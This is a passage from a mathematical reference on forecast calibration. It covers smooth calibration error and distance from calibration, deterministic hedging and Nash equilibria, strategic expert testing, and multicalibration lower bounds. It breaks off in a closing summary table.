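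A better strategy for the labeler could narrow the gap but not close it. The pointer's coin-tossing strategy preserves about n^0.317 signs on n cells, so ε can't exceed about 0.683. Even at that value, Dai and Fishelson's formula gives an exponent of 0.614, well above the lower bound's 0.54389.

An exact solution of the game with n cells and n rounds would not settle the minimax rate either. Suppose the best pointer and the best labeler left exactly n^(1−0.0343) signs. Dagan and colleagues' conversion for the adversary would then give a lower bound of about T^0.655, while Dai and Fishelson's conversion for the forecaster would still give an upper bound of T^0.663. To find the minimax rate through this game, theorists would also need conversions from signs to calibration error that lose less.

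## Measures that forgive small differences between forecasts

The minimax rate of ordinary calibration is still unknown, but theorists have found the exact rate, √T, for measures that treat nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same. A forecaster can also succeed under these measures without randomizing.

### A hair's breadth apart

If it rains on half of T days, a constant forecast of 50% has no calibration error. But if the forecaster changes each forecast by a different amount, too small for anyone to notice, every day gets its own bin and the cumulative error rises to about T/2.

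Grouping forecasts into wider bins only moves the problem to the edges of the bins. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which half the forecasts are just below 50% and their events never happen, while the other half are just above 50% and their events always happen. With an odd number of equal bins, all the forecasts fall in the middle bin and the average error is about 0. With an even number, 50% is a bin edge and the average error is about ½. The paper cites two studies of machine-learning models in which changing the number of bins could change which of two models looked better calibrated.

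### Smooth calibration error

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 are wet, and 29.99% on another 100 days, of which 80 are wet. The first group has about 50 fewer wet days than forecast and the second has about 50 more, so the cumulative calibration error is about 100 days. But every forecast is about 30%, and it rains on 90 of the 300 days, which is also 30%.

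The smooth calibration error lets such errors cancel. As before, n(x) is the number of days with forecast x and r(x) the number of those that were wet. We give each forecast x a weight f(x) between −1 and 1 and take the largest possible value of

Σ f(x) · (r(x) − x·n(x))

The weights of two forecasts may differ by no more than the forecasts do. Without this condition, we could give every bin with a surplus a weight of 1 and every bin with a shortfall a weight of −1, which would produce the ordinary cumulative error.

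In Foster and Hart's example, the two weights can differ by at most 0.0002, so the smooth error is only about 0.02 of a day. Errors at forecasts that are far apart cancel much less. The 100-day record at the start of this reference had a surplus of 5 days at 30% and a shortfall of 2 at 70%. Weights of 1 and 0.6 give the largest total, 5 − 1.2 = 3.8 days, compared with an ordinary error of 7.

Kakade and Foster (2004) used a measure of this kind, which they called "weak calibration", in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*. Foster and Hart's definition differs slightly because it averages the errors around each forecast, but if either measure tends to zero, so does the other.

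A small smooth error can hide large losses for people who act on a sharp threshold. Suppose a traveller finds carrying an umbrella 0.3 times as bad as getting wet, and carries one whenever the forecast is above 30%. In the 300-day example, they carry it on the 200 days that are nearly all dry and leave it at home on the 100 days that are mostly wet. Compared with someone who knew the frequency of rain in each bin, they lose the equivalent of 100 soakings, even though the smooth error is tiny.

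In 2021 Foster and Hart argued that this matters little, because the two actions are almost equally good near the threshold and people can switch between them gradually. In the example, suppose a traveller's chance of carrying the umbrella rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 29% to 1 at 31%. That traveller does about as well as someone who hears "about 30%" every day. The argument is reasonable for people who can respond this way, but forecasts used with a fixed cut-off, such as a legal limit, still need ordinary calibration.

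### Distance to a calibrated record

Błasiok and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, which asks how much we would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, adapted it to daily forecasts. If the forecasts were p₁, …, p_T, the calibration distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ |p_t − q_t|

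where q₁, …, q_T are forecasts that would have been perfectly calibrated for the same weather. In the 300-day example, changing every forecast to 30% costs 0.03 of a day in total.

The distance is never more than the ordinary cumulative error, because we can always change each forecast to the frequency in its bin. For the 100-day record, these changes add up to 7 days, but a smaller total is possible. We take 7 of the 20 wet days with a 30% forecast and group them with the 50 days at 70%. The larger group then has 40 wet days out of 57, so we change its forecasts to 40/57, or about 70.2%. The other group has 13 wet days out of 43, so its forecasts become about 30.2%.

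Every change raises a forecast, and the changes add up to 3 days. This is the smallest total change that can make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, because they must then add up to the number of wet days, 53, and the original forecasts add up to 50.

The repair picks out wet days in hindsight, which no forecaster could have done in advance. The distance therefore measures how close the forecasts are to some calibrated record, even if no one could have produced that record. Qiao and Zheng like the measure because a forecaster can easily prove the distance is small by presenting the alternative forecasts.

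The smooth error is closely related to a version of the distance that lets us split a day between several forecasts. Take two days with a 49% forecast and two with a 51% forecast, with one wet day in each pair. Without splitting days, the smallest change that calibrates the forecasts moves all four to 50%, for a total change of 0.04. If we can split days, we can move 2% of the wet day from 49% to 51% and 2% of a dry day in the other direction. This calibrates both groups with a total change of only 0.0008, because we move 0.04 of a day by 0.02.

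Błasiok and colleagues proved that this "lower" distance is always between half and twice the smooth error. Wang and Yang (2026) proved in *Sharp Integrality Gaps in Calibration Distance* that forbidding splits adds at most 41 × T^(1/3) to the distance, and that for some records it adds an amount of order T^(1/3). That is too little to affect a rate of √T, so the smooth error and the calibration distance have the same minimax rate.

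### Continuous calibration

Foster and Hart's 2021 version smooths the bins. Each forecast counts partly towards several overlapping bins, with shares that add up to 1 and change continuously with the forecast. For example, with bins at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a 30% forecast could count 80% towards the 25% bin and 20% towards the 50% bin. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if the average error tends to zero for every such system of bins. Ordinary calibration implies continuous calibration, which implies smooth calibration. Foster and Hart also constructed an infinite system of bins for which, if the average error tends to zero, it does so for every other system too.

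### Why the forecaster no longer needs to randomize

In the forecast hedging example, the 25% bin had 2 too many rainy days and the 50% bin had 1 too few. The forecaster had to choose between 25% and 50% at random, because any number in between would have had its own bin. With overlapping bins, the forecaster can announce a number in between.

The right forecast here is about 42%, which counts ⅓ towards the 25% bin and ⅔ towards the 50% bin. Weighting the past totals by these shares gives ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. Today's error therefore moves one bin's total away from zero and the other's towards it, and the effects on the sum of the squared totals roughly cancel. That sum rises from 5 to 5.19 if it rains and to 5.10 if it stays dry.

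A suitable forecast always exists. For each possible forecast, we can work out the weighted sum of the past totals, and this sum changes continuously with the forecast. There are three cases:

- If the sum is zero or negative at 0%, the forecaster says 0%. Today's error cannot be negative, so it cannot add to a shortfall.
- If the sum is zero or positive at 100%, the forecaster says 100%, for the same reason in reverse.
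- Otherwise the sum is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so it is zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster announces that value.

The sum of the squared totals over all bins then grows by at most 1 a day, whatever the weather. After T days each total is at most √T, so the error per day tends to zero.

For events with more than two outcomes, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. They apply it to a function that shifts each possible forecast in the direction of the past errors around it. A forecast that the function leaves unchanged hedges against every outcome.

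The bins used in the standard calibration error do not allow this, because the past error can jump from positive to negative between neighbouring forecasts without ever being zero. Oakes's adversary exploits such a jump.

The same argument explains why the forecaster can announce the forecast before the adversary chooses the weather. A randomized forecaster's hedge works only on average over the random draw, so the adversary must not see the draw before choosing. The deterministic hedge works whichever weather the adversary chooses, so knowing the forecast doesn't help the adversary. Foster and Hart call forecasts that others can see in advance "leaky". In 2018 they proved that a deterministic procedure can guarantee smooth calibration even when its forecasts are leaky, using a finite grid of forecasts and remembering only a fixed number of recent days.

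A leaky forecast can change the outcome if people react to it. For example, a forecast of c for a traffic jam might keep some drivers at home, so that the chance of a jam becomes 90% − c/2. A forecast of 80% then leads to a jam half the time, and a forecast of 20% leads to one 80% of the time. Only a forecast of 60% matches the resulting chance of a jam. If that chance changes continuously with the forecast, as it does here, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must announce something close to such a self-fulfilling value on most days.

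### From calibrated forecasts to equilibrium

In a game, the players both use the forecasts and produce the outcomes. When players choose best replies to calibrated forecasts, Foster and Vohra's result guarantees only correlated equilibria, in which the players may follow a shared signal such as a traffic light.

In a Nash equilibrium, each player chooses a mixed strategy that is a best reply to the others, and the players draw their moves independently, without a signal. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false. For example, two drivers who take turns according to a traffic light are in a correlated equilibrium that independent draws could not reproduce.

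Kakade and Foster used deterministic forecasts to get from correlated equilibria to Nash equilibria, and Foster and Hart later simplified the proof. In every round:

1. All the players run the same deterministic procedure and so get the same forecast of everyone's mixed strategy.
2. Each player plays a mixed strategy that is nearly a best reply to the forecast and changes continuously with it.
3. Everyone sees the moves and adds them to the record.

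Matching pennies shows why this works. If the shared forecast is that each player will choose heads 70% of the time, the player who wants to match will almost always choose heads, and the player who wants to differ will almost always choose tails. The forecast of heads for the second player is then far too high, so a calibrated procedure cannot keep making such forecasts. Only forecasts close to 50% for both players lead to play that agrees with them, and the game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin.

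In general, calibration makes the forecast close to actual play in most rounds. Each player's strategy is nearly a best reply to the forecast, so in those rounds it is also nearly a best reply to what the others are doing, and the players are in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Foster and Hart proved that the share of rounds with such play tends to 1. This is stronger than the result for correlated equilibria, which concerns only averages over many rounds.

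The players don't need to know each other's payoffs, but they must agree on a forecasting procedure beforehand. If they randomized privately, they could end up with different forecasts, and the argument would fail. They could also use a public random draw or a central forecaster, since leaking the forecasts does no harm.

The calculation can also be very hard. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, a 2012 paper by Hazan and Kakade, connects weak calibration to computing approximate Nash equilibria, and researchers doubt that a fast general method for this exists. For yes/no events the calculation is easy, because the forecaster only has to find where a function crosses zero.

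### Why coin tosses force so little error

Qiao and Zheng were the first to look for the minimax rate of the calibration distance. They used Hart's minimax argument to prove that a forecaster can keep the expected distance to at most order √T. As in Hart's proof, a forecaster who knew the chance of rain could announce it, and any remaining distance would come from random variation in the outcomes.

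Chance errors add less to these measures because they largely cancel between nearby forecasts. If we divide the range of forecasts into K equal intervals, the chance errors in the separate intervals add up to about √(KT) days, but the weights vary by only about 1/K within each interval. This level of detail therefore adds an error of about √(KT)/K = √(T/K). Summing over K = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on gives a total of order √T.

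Qiao and Zheng found a forecaster whose expected distance from calibration against a fair coin is at most of order (log T)^(3/2), even though the coin forces an ordinary calibration error of order √T.

With a million days to forecast, this forecaster says 50% on each of the first 500,000. The number of wet days might be 354 higher than expected, which is one standard deviation. The forecaster then says 50.2%, slightly more than the true chance of 50%, so on average the surplus shrinks by 0.002 of a day per forecast and disappears after about 177,000 more days.

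The 50% bin still has a surplus of about 354 days, and the 50.2% bin has a shortfall of the same size, so the ordinary calibration error is about 700 days. But the weights of the two bins can differ by at most 0.002, so the smooth error is only about 354 × 0.002, or 0.7 days. Once the surplus is gone, the forecaster repeats the procedure on the remaining days, and each repetition leaves fewer days in which new errors can arise by chance.

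This strategy is clever, but it exposes a weakness of the measure, since a forecaster who knows that the chance is 50% gets a better score by saying something else. Qiao and Zheng acknowledge the problem and point out that a forecaster sometimes has to lie in this way even to be perfectly calibrated.

To force more error, their adversary tosses a fair coin but stops early if the running surplus or shortfall becomes large, so the forecaster must keep it small throughout. A million days can be split into 100 blocks of 10,000 days. In a typical block, luck shifts the surplus or shortfall by about 50 to 100 days, and the forecaster must move the forecasts by up to one percentage point to compensate. This adds about 10,000 × 0.01² = 1 day of smooth error per block, or 100 days in all. In general, the adversary forces an error of order T^(1/3), which left the minimax rate somewhere between T^(1/3)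 and √T.

### An imaginary record

Qiao and Zheng's proof of the √T guarantee gave no practical method, because the forecaster would have to solve a game whose size is doubly exponential in T. They asked for a method that is explicit, efficient and deterministic. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) gave one in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, with a proof of about a page.

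Their forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 and keeps an imaginary record, in which they get to choose between two neighbouring forecasts after seeing the weather. Each day they:

1. Find two neighbouring grid values such that, in the imaginary record, it has not rained too rarely for the lower one or too often for the upper one.
2. Announce either of them.
3. After seeing the weather, enter the day in the imaginary record under the upper value if it rained and the lower value if it stayed dry.

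Here are the first five days with m = 4, if the forecaster always takes the lowest suitable pair and announces the lower value. The last column gives the imaginary bin's surplus of rainy days after the entry.

| Day | Pair | Announced | Weather | Imaginary forecast | Surplus in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25% | 0% | wet | 25% | +0.75 |
| 2 | 25%, 50% | 25% | wet | 50% | +0.50 |
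| 3 | 50%, 75% | 50% | dry | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 25%, 50% | 25% | dry | 25% | +0.50 |
| 5 | 25%, 50% | 25% | wet | 50% | +0.50 |

The total error in an imaginary bin never exceeds one day. A wet day goes to a bin without a surplus of wet days and a dry day to a bin without a shortfall, so the new error never has the same sign as the bin's existing total. Gupta and Ramdas used the same idea when they let the forecaster announce both neighbouring probabilities.

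With m + 1 bins, the imaginary record has a cumulative calibration error of at most m + 1, so its calibration distance is at most m + 1 too. Each actual forecast differs from the imaginary one by at most 1/m, which adds at most T/m. The total is

m + 1 + T/m

With m = √T, the bound is 2√T + 1. For a million days, the forecaster uses steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and the distance is at most 2,001, or about 0.2 percentage points per forecast. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' bound holds for every sequence of weather, not just on average. Because the rule is deterministic, some sequences still give it an ordinary calibration error of at least T/2.

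### An adversary that leans with the error

In November 2026 Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on √T by more than a constant factor. They state that GPT-6 Astra partly developed the proof ideas under their guidance.

Their adversary changes the coin. Let S be the number of wet days so far minus the sum of the forecasts, and let r = √T/3. Each day the adversary follows two rules:

1. As long as S is between −r and r, make it rain with probability ½ + S/(4r).
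2. Once S reaches r or −r, stop tossing coins. Make it rain every day if S is positive, and keep every day dry if it is negative.

The second rule is early stopping again, which guarantees a smooth error of at least r. The first rule penalizes the forecaster for avoiding that outcome.

For a million days, r is about 333. If the surplus S is 200, the chance of rain is 65%. To reduce the surplus, the forecaster must announce more than 65%, say 66%. We can measure how this correction affects the error by giving each forecast x the weight ½ − x, which the definition of smooth error allows. The expected error on the day is −0.01 and the weight is −0.16, so the weighted error grows by 0.0016. Against a fair coin, the same correction would mean announcing 51%, with a weight of −0.01, and the weighted error would grow by only 0.0001. The increase is 16 times as large at 66% because the forecast is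 already far from 50%.

For the general proof, let A be the running sum of these weighted errors. Write d for the amount by which today's forecast exceeds the chance of rain, v for the variance of today's weather, and λ for 1/(4r). While the adversary is still tossing coins, the expected changes are:

- in A: λSd + d²
- in S²: v − 2Sd + d²

To keep S² small, a forecaster must make Sd positive, but this increases A. If we add λ/2 times the change in S² to the change in A, the terms with Sd cancel, leaving at least λv/2 whatever the forecaster does. The chance of rain stays between 25% and 75%, so v is at least 3/16.

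Over a million days, λv/2 is at least 0.00007 per day, or at least 70 days in total. Ji and Gu show that the smooth error is at least A + |S|/2, and that |S|/2 exceeds the S² term. The expected smooth error is therefore at least 70 days if the adversary never stops early.

The forecaster may also let S reach the limit some of the time. If this happens with probability h, the expected smooth error is at least 333h, because of early stopping, and also at least about 70 × (1 − h), because the coin tosses last for the whole horizon the rest of the time. The forecaster does best when the two bounds are equal, at h = 27/155, or about 17%. Both are then 58 days. For any horizon, the same calculation gives

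expected smooth calibration error ≥ (9/155) × √T

The calibration distance is at least half the smooth error, so its expected value is at least (9/310) × √T, or 29 days for a million forecasts. This is far below the 2,001 days that the imaginary record guarantees, but the ratio between the two bounds doesn't grow with the horizon.

An oblivious adversary can force the same error. Before the first day, the adversary simulates the whole game against the forecaster's average forecasts, which it computes day by day from the forecasting rule. It then uses the simulated weather in the real game. Randomizing around those averages cannot help the forecaster, because for any fixed weather the expected weighted errors in the proof are at least as large for random forecasts as for their averages. This does not hold for ordinary calibration error, which the forecaster can keep small only by randomizing.

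## Stricter tests, and what passing them shows

Every guarantee so far holds for a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. Foster and Hart acknowledge that this casts doubt on calibration as a test of expertise. Failing the test can still be informative. Foster and Vohra cite Philip Tetlock's study of pundits, in which optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance, but only 15% came true. Passing shows much less, because the forecaster may have hedged.

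Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls the study of this problem "strategic hypothesis testing". An informed forecaster knows the true distribution of the weather, while an ignorant one knows only how the tester will judge the forecasts. The tester wants a test that the informed forecaster will pass and the ignorant one will fail.

### Checking more sets of days

A stricter test checks calibration on many sets of days. Suppose two dry days and two wet days alternate forever, and a forecaster says 50% every day. Foster and Vohra point out that it rains on half of all days, half of the odd-numbered days and half of the even-numbered ones. But it always rains after two dry days, so an inspector who checks only the days that follow two dry ones will find the forecasts miscalibrated. As with Dawid's admissible selections, the inspector must decide before each day whether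 to count it.

An ignorant forecaster can prepare for any list of such rules. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple method for the case where the only rule counts every day. The forecaster says 100% if it has rained more often than the forecasts implied, 0% if less often, and 50% if the two match. The number of wet days then never differs from the sum of the forecasts by more than half a day.

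With k rules, the forecaster tracks a separate surplus of rainy days for each. Each evening they add up the surpluses of the rules that include tomorrow, and forecast 100% if the total is positive and 0% otherwise. Tomorrow's error then can't make a positive total larger or a negative total more negative. The sum of the squared surpluses therefore grows by at most k a day, and no surplus or shortfall exceeds √(kT) after T days. For 100 rules and a million days, this limit is 10,000 days, or 1% of the total.

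Ehud Lehrer proved a much more general result in 2001. Shmaya (2008) describes it in *Many inspections are manipulable*. The inspector draws a checking rule at random, and a forecaster who knows each rule's probability of being drawn can pass with probability one without randomizing. If every rule on an infinite list has a positive probability, the forecaster passes them all. This is compatible with Oakes's result because the list need not include the rule that checks only the days on which this forecaster says less than 50%. If the list contains every rule that a computer program can follow, no program can carry out the forecaster's method.

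A forecaster who says only 0% and 100% would do badly if an inspector checked the 100% days separately. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra therefore considered rules that also use the forecast to select days, such as "even-numbered days with a forecast below 50%". In 2003 they proved that a randomized forecaster can pass any countable list of these rules on every sequence. Such a list can include every comparison of forecasts with frequencies that a program could make.

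### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass other tests besides calibration. His result covers any rule that takes the forecasts and weather of n days and returns "pass" or "fail". If an informed forecaster passes with probability at least 95%, whatever the true distribution, then an ignorant forecaster can pass with probability as close to 95% as we like, on every sequence of weather.

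Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, give a short proof, which uses a game between the forecaster and Nature:

1. Nature picks a sequence of n wet and dry days. The forecaster picks a theory, meaning a probability distribution over such sequences, and announces its conditional probability of rain each day. The forecaster wins by passing the test.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows Nature's mixed strategy. That strategy is a distribution over sequences, so it is itself a theory. The forecaster can announce it and is then an informed forecaster, who passes with probability at least 95%.
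3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every mixed strategy. By the minimax theorem, there is a single random choice of theory that does almost as well against all of them, including every fixed sequence.

Von Neumann's theorem doesn't apply directly, because there are infinitely many theories. Sandroni used an extension that Ky Fan proved in 1953, which applies here because n days have only 2ⁿ possible weather sequences. The "almost" is necessary because the forecaster may be able to get arbitrarily close to the best possible probability without reaching it.

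The argument is the same as Hart's, but step 2 is easier. Hart had to calculate how much error an informed forecaster would have after rounding, whereas here the assumption about the test already guarantees the good reply.

### Beating a rival by tossing a coin

The theorem covers tests that seem much harder than calibration. In one of Olszewski and Sandroni's examples, an imaginary rival changes every probability the forecaster gives, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to those of 50% or less and subtracting 10 from those above 50%. The forecaster passes if the probability the rival gave to the observed weather, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it, shrinks to zero.

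An informed forecaster passes because the rival's forecasts are worse than the true chances. A forecaster who knows nothing can lose every day to an adversary like Oakes's if the forecasts are deterministic, but can pass by tossing a coin each evening to choose between 50% and 50.1%. The table shows the factor by which each day multiplies the ratio.

| Forecast | Rival's forecast | Ratio if it rains | Ratio if it stays dry |
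|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | × 1.20 | × 0.80 |
| 50.1% | 40.1% | × 0.80 | × 1.20 |

Whatever the weather, the ratio is equally likely to rise by about 20% or to fall by about 20%. One rise and one fall multiply it by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it shrinks in the long run, typically to about a billionth after 1,000 days. The forecaster has said "about 50%" every day, and would have passed even if it had rained on all 1,000 days.

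A fixed pass mark for the Brier score doesn't solve the problem either. Any mark strict enough to fail a constant forecast of 50% also fails an informed forecaster when the weather is as random as a fair coin toss. Scores are more useful for comparing forecasters than for passing or failing them.

The ignorant forecaster needs to know either the test or the odds of each test the tester might choose. Foster and Vohra argue that keeping the test secret doesn't protect the tester, because a random choice among good tests is itself a good test. But the forecaster can prepare for that random choice only by knowing the odds. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that every strategy is almost certain to fail some good test under some pattern of weather. A tester who can keep the odds secret too therefore has some protection.

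### Tests without a deadline

Sandroni's tests end after a fixed number of days. In 2008 Olszewski and Sandroni let the tester wait as long as she likes before failing a forecaster, provided that her decision depends only on the weather and predictions up to then. An ignorant forecaster can still pass with almost the same probability as an informed one. The minimax theorem is harder to apply to an endless record, and they made it work by limiting each day's forecast to a carefully chosen finite set.

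Shmaya extended the result to tests whose verdict depends on the entire infinite record, such as long-run calibration. He treated forecasting as a game with infinitely many rounds and used a theorem about such games that Donald Martin proved in 1998. The theorem requires the test to be a Borel function, meaning we can build its verdict from facts about finite stretches of the record in countably many logical steps. Ordinary statistical tests meet this condition. Shmaya also proved that some non-Borel tests defeat every ignorant forecaster, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives the tester no procedure to follow.

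Money doesn't help the tester screen out ignorant forecasters in this setting. Suppose failing costs the forecaster 100 pounds. An informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, so a fee of 5 pounds is enough to attract them. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that an ignorant forecaster's risk of failing is at most slightly above 5%, so any fee above 5 pounds can attract them too.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) considers contracts that test whether someone can learn. Acquiring information raises an expert's expected payoff at the beliefs where they are least willing to accept the contract. A contract can therefore attract people who can learn and deter those who can't.

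### Asking for the whole theory

In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg got around Sandroni's theorem by requiring the forecaster to state a complete theory before the first day, including the forecasts it would give after weather that never happens. As Foster and Vohra explain, the tester assigns each theory a set of sequences that has probability one under the theory but is topologically small in Belot's sense. For the theory that a fair coin decides the weather, the set could be the sequences in which the frequency of rain approaches one half. The forecaster fails if the actual weather falls outside the set.

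Only a topologically small collection of distributions gives this set a positive probability, so a forecaster with a single wrong theory will fail under most distributions, in the topological sense of "most". But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that a forecaster who chooses a theory at random in a suitable way can still pass the test. Dekel and Feinberg's modified version prevents this, but it relies on the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove. Olszewski and Sandroni removed that assumption in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009).

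These tests require far more than daily forecasts. The tester may reject a theory today partly because it claims that rain tomorrow would be followed by rain the day after, before she has data on either day. Exposing an ignorant forecaster can also take an extremely long time, and how long depends on the forecaster's strategy. Sandroni and Shmaya concede that "most" in the topological sense implies nothing about the probability of exposing anyone.

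### Knowing something about the climate

A tester who can rule out some theories in advance may be better able to tell informed forecasters from ignorant ones. Suppose everyone agrees that it rains each day independently with the same probability, but only an informed forecaster knows that probability and announces it every day. The tester can require every forecast to equal the long-run frequency of rain, so an ignorant forecaster would have to guess that frequency on the first evening.

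The minimax argument fails here because Nature can mix theories but the forecaster can't. If Nature chooses at random between a 30% coin and a 70% coin, the right forecasts start at 50% and move towards 30% or 70%, but the rules require the forecaster to give the same number every day.

Sandroni and Shmaya allow these mixtures, so the forecaster may use any exchangeable theory. A forecaster with no knowledge can then pass any finite test again, but they construct a test on the infinite record that such a forecaster can't pass. By a theorem of de Finetti, an exchangeable theory amounts to a coin whose bias was drawn from some prior distribution. The tester can gradually work out this prior from the forecasts. If a forecaster says 1/2 on the first evening and 2/3 after one wet day, the prior's mean is 1/2, and the mean of the squared bias is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Later forecasts give the means of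 the higher powers, and together these determine the prior. The long-run frequency of rain gives the bias. The tester then checks the prior against that single value, again using topologically small sets.

This test can fail someone whose forecasts are very good. For example, the forecaster from Dawid's coin model approaches the true chance in every exchangeable climate. If the climate is unrestricted, no ignorant forecaster can always approach the true chances, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass any Borel test of daily forecasts that an informed one would pass. Knowing the climate in advance is therefore different from making useful forecasts.

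Nabil Al-Najjar and three colleagues proposed a restriction that suits scientific theories better. They assume that a forecaster will eventually learn enough from data to predict long-run frequencies. The forecaster must name a date by which this will happen, and the tester checks the predictions made then. According to Foster and Vohra, an informed forecaster passes this test and an ignorant one can't, provided both use theories of this kind.

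### Limits on computing power

Sandroni's proof shows that a winning strategy exists, but the strategy may be too complex to compute. In 2009 Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that is quick to run but hard for an uninformed forecaster to pass. In their test, the weather encodes a number, followed by a list of its factors. The tester checks the list by multiplying the factors and, if it is correct, fails any forecaster who had not given it a high probability.

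An informed forecaster passes by reporting the true chances, but an uninformed one would have to factor the numbers. Factoring large numbers is hard, and much of modern cryptography relies on that difficulty. The test works only if the forecaster lacks an efficient factoring method, and it is an unrealistic model of rain. But it shows that an uninformed forecaster may need far more computing power to pass a test than the tester needs to run it, so a simple test can still be informative about a forecaster whose computing power is limited.

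### Comparing two forecasters

Testers can often compare several forecasters. In the earlier Markov climate, suppose forecaster A announces the true chance each day (80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one), while B always says 50%. B is calibrated, but when A says 80% and B says 50%, it rains 80% of the time. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed checking each forecaster on sets of days that depend on the other's forecasts. They proved that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing this test when the other is informed.

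Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead compared the probabilities that two forecasters gave to the weather that occurred. In the example, after 100 days, A's probability for the whole record is typically about 200 million times B's. Their test can identify an informed forecaster within a fixed number of days, and it uses only the forecasts actually made.

Both approaches assume that one of the forecasters is informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if neither is, both can independently produce false forecasts that pass. The uninformed forecaster must also be unaware of the rival's method, because otherwise they could prepare for the comparison as they would for any other known test.

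### Calibration within groups

More checks can make forecasts more useful, even if they don't prove expertise. A farmer may need forecasts that are calibrated in the growing season, and averages over the whole year could hide errors there. Computer scientists use the term multicalibration for calibration within many groups of days. Before each forecast, the forecaster learns some facts about the day, called its context. Each group has a rule for which days belong to it, based on the context and sometimes on the forecast too. The multicalibration error is the largest cumulative calibration error in any group.

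The best known methods keep this error to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for any list of groups, as long as the number of groups is at most a fixed power of T. The bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so using a million groups instead of three raises it by a factor of about 3.5. Passing a million checks of this kind therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster knew anything in advance either.

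The three-group lower bound mentioned earlier shows that no method can achieve a lower exponent if the groups may depend on the forecast. Collina, Lu, Noarov and Roth proved it in January 2026 in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*. Their adversary fixes everything in advance and even reveals each day's true chance of rain. For a million days, the chances could run through 25%, 26% and so on up to 75%, over and over. The three groups are:

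- days when the forecast is too high by at least a small margin
- days when it is too low by at least that margin
- days when it is within the margin of the true chance

A forecaster who announces the true chance every day uses 51 bins, and the random errors in these bins add up to about 2,700 days. In ordinary calibration, the forecaster could reduce the expected error to about 380 days by saying 50% every day. But when the true chance is below 50%, that forecast is too high. Over all such days, it rains on about 64,000 fewer days than forecast, and all of this error falls in the first group.

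Small departures don't help enough either. A forecaster who departs by at least 0.1 percentage points every day has an expected error of at least 1,000 days in the first two groups together, so at least 500 in one of them. A forecaster who never departs by more than that can cancel at most 1,000 of the 2,700 days of luck.

The forecaster might also try to reduce the luck by choosing which days to be honest. For example, they could honestly announce a 40% chance until the luck in that bin returned to zero, and then announce something else when the chance is 40%. Collina and colleagues show that this can reduce the luck by at most a constant factor if, on average, at least half the forecasts for that chance are honest. If fewer than half are honest for too many of the chances, the errors in the first two groups become large.

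Over T rounds, the adversary uses about T^(1/3) different chances and a margin proportional to 1/T^(1/3). The error from luck and the error from departing from the true chances are then both of order T^(2/3). The methods that achieve a lower rate for ordinary calibration rely on deliberate departures, which increase the error measured on these groups.

### Groups that ignore the forecast

A small number of groups can't have this effect if the groups depend only on the context. Suppose the groups are weekends and winter days. The forecaster can run four copies of an ordinary calibration method, one each for winter weekends, winter weekdays, other weekends and other weekdays. With k groups, there are at most 2^k combinations, so for a fixed k the error grows no faster than in ordinary calibration. This approach doesn't work for groups that depend on the forecast, because the forecaster would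 need to know today's group before choosing today's forecast.

In their other main result, Collina and colleagues show that the rate returns to T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, if the number of context groups can grow like (log T)³. The context again reveals the true chance of rain. The groups can't depend on the forecast, so they detect dishonest forecasts indirectly, using patterns of plus and minus signs called Walsh functions.

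Suppose there are only four possible chances of rain. A plus in the last column marks each chance below a forecast of 35%.

| Chance of rain | W₁ | W₂ | W₃ | W₄ | Below 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | + | + | + | + | + |
| 40% | + | + | − | − | − |
| 60% | + | − | + | − | − |
| 70% | + | − | − | + | − |

The last column equals ½ × (W₂ + W₃ + W₄ − W₁), if we read the signs as +1 and −1. Each W gives two groups, its plus days and its minus days, and neither group depends on the forecast. If the calibration error is small in all these groups, it must also be small when we combine them to match the last column. That combination counts the error as positive when a forecast is too high and reverses the error's sign when a forecast is too low, so its expected value is the total distance between the forecasts and the true chances.

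The same works for any number of chances and any forecast, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most order log T. A forecaster with a small error in every group must therefore stay close to the true chances on average. That requires many different forecast values, and the effects of luck then accumulate in their bins. The forecaster can choose bins in response to past luck, but this reduces the total by at most a logarithmic factor. The final bound is of order T^(2/3)/(log T)². A full set of Walsh functions would contain about T^(1/3) patterns, but the proof shows that a selection of order (log T)³ of them approximates the necessary combinations well enough.

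The table gives the exponents of T for each case, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Groups | Exponent an adversary can force | Exponent a forecaster can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary calibration) | 0.54389 | 0.66294 |
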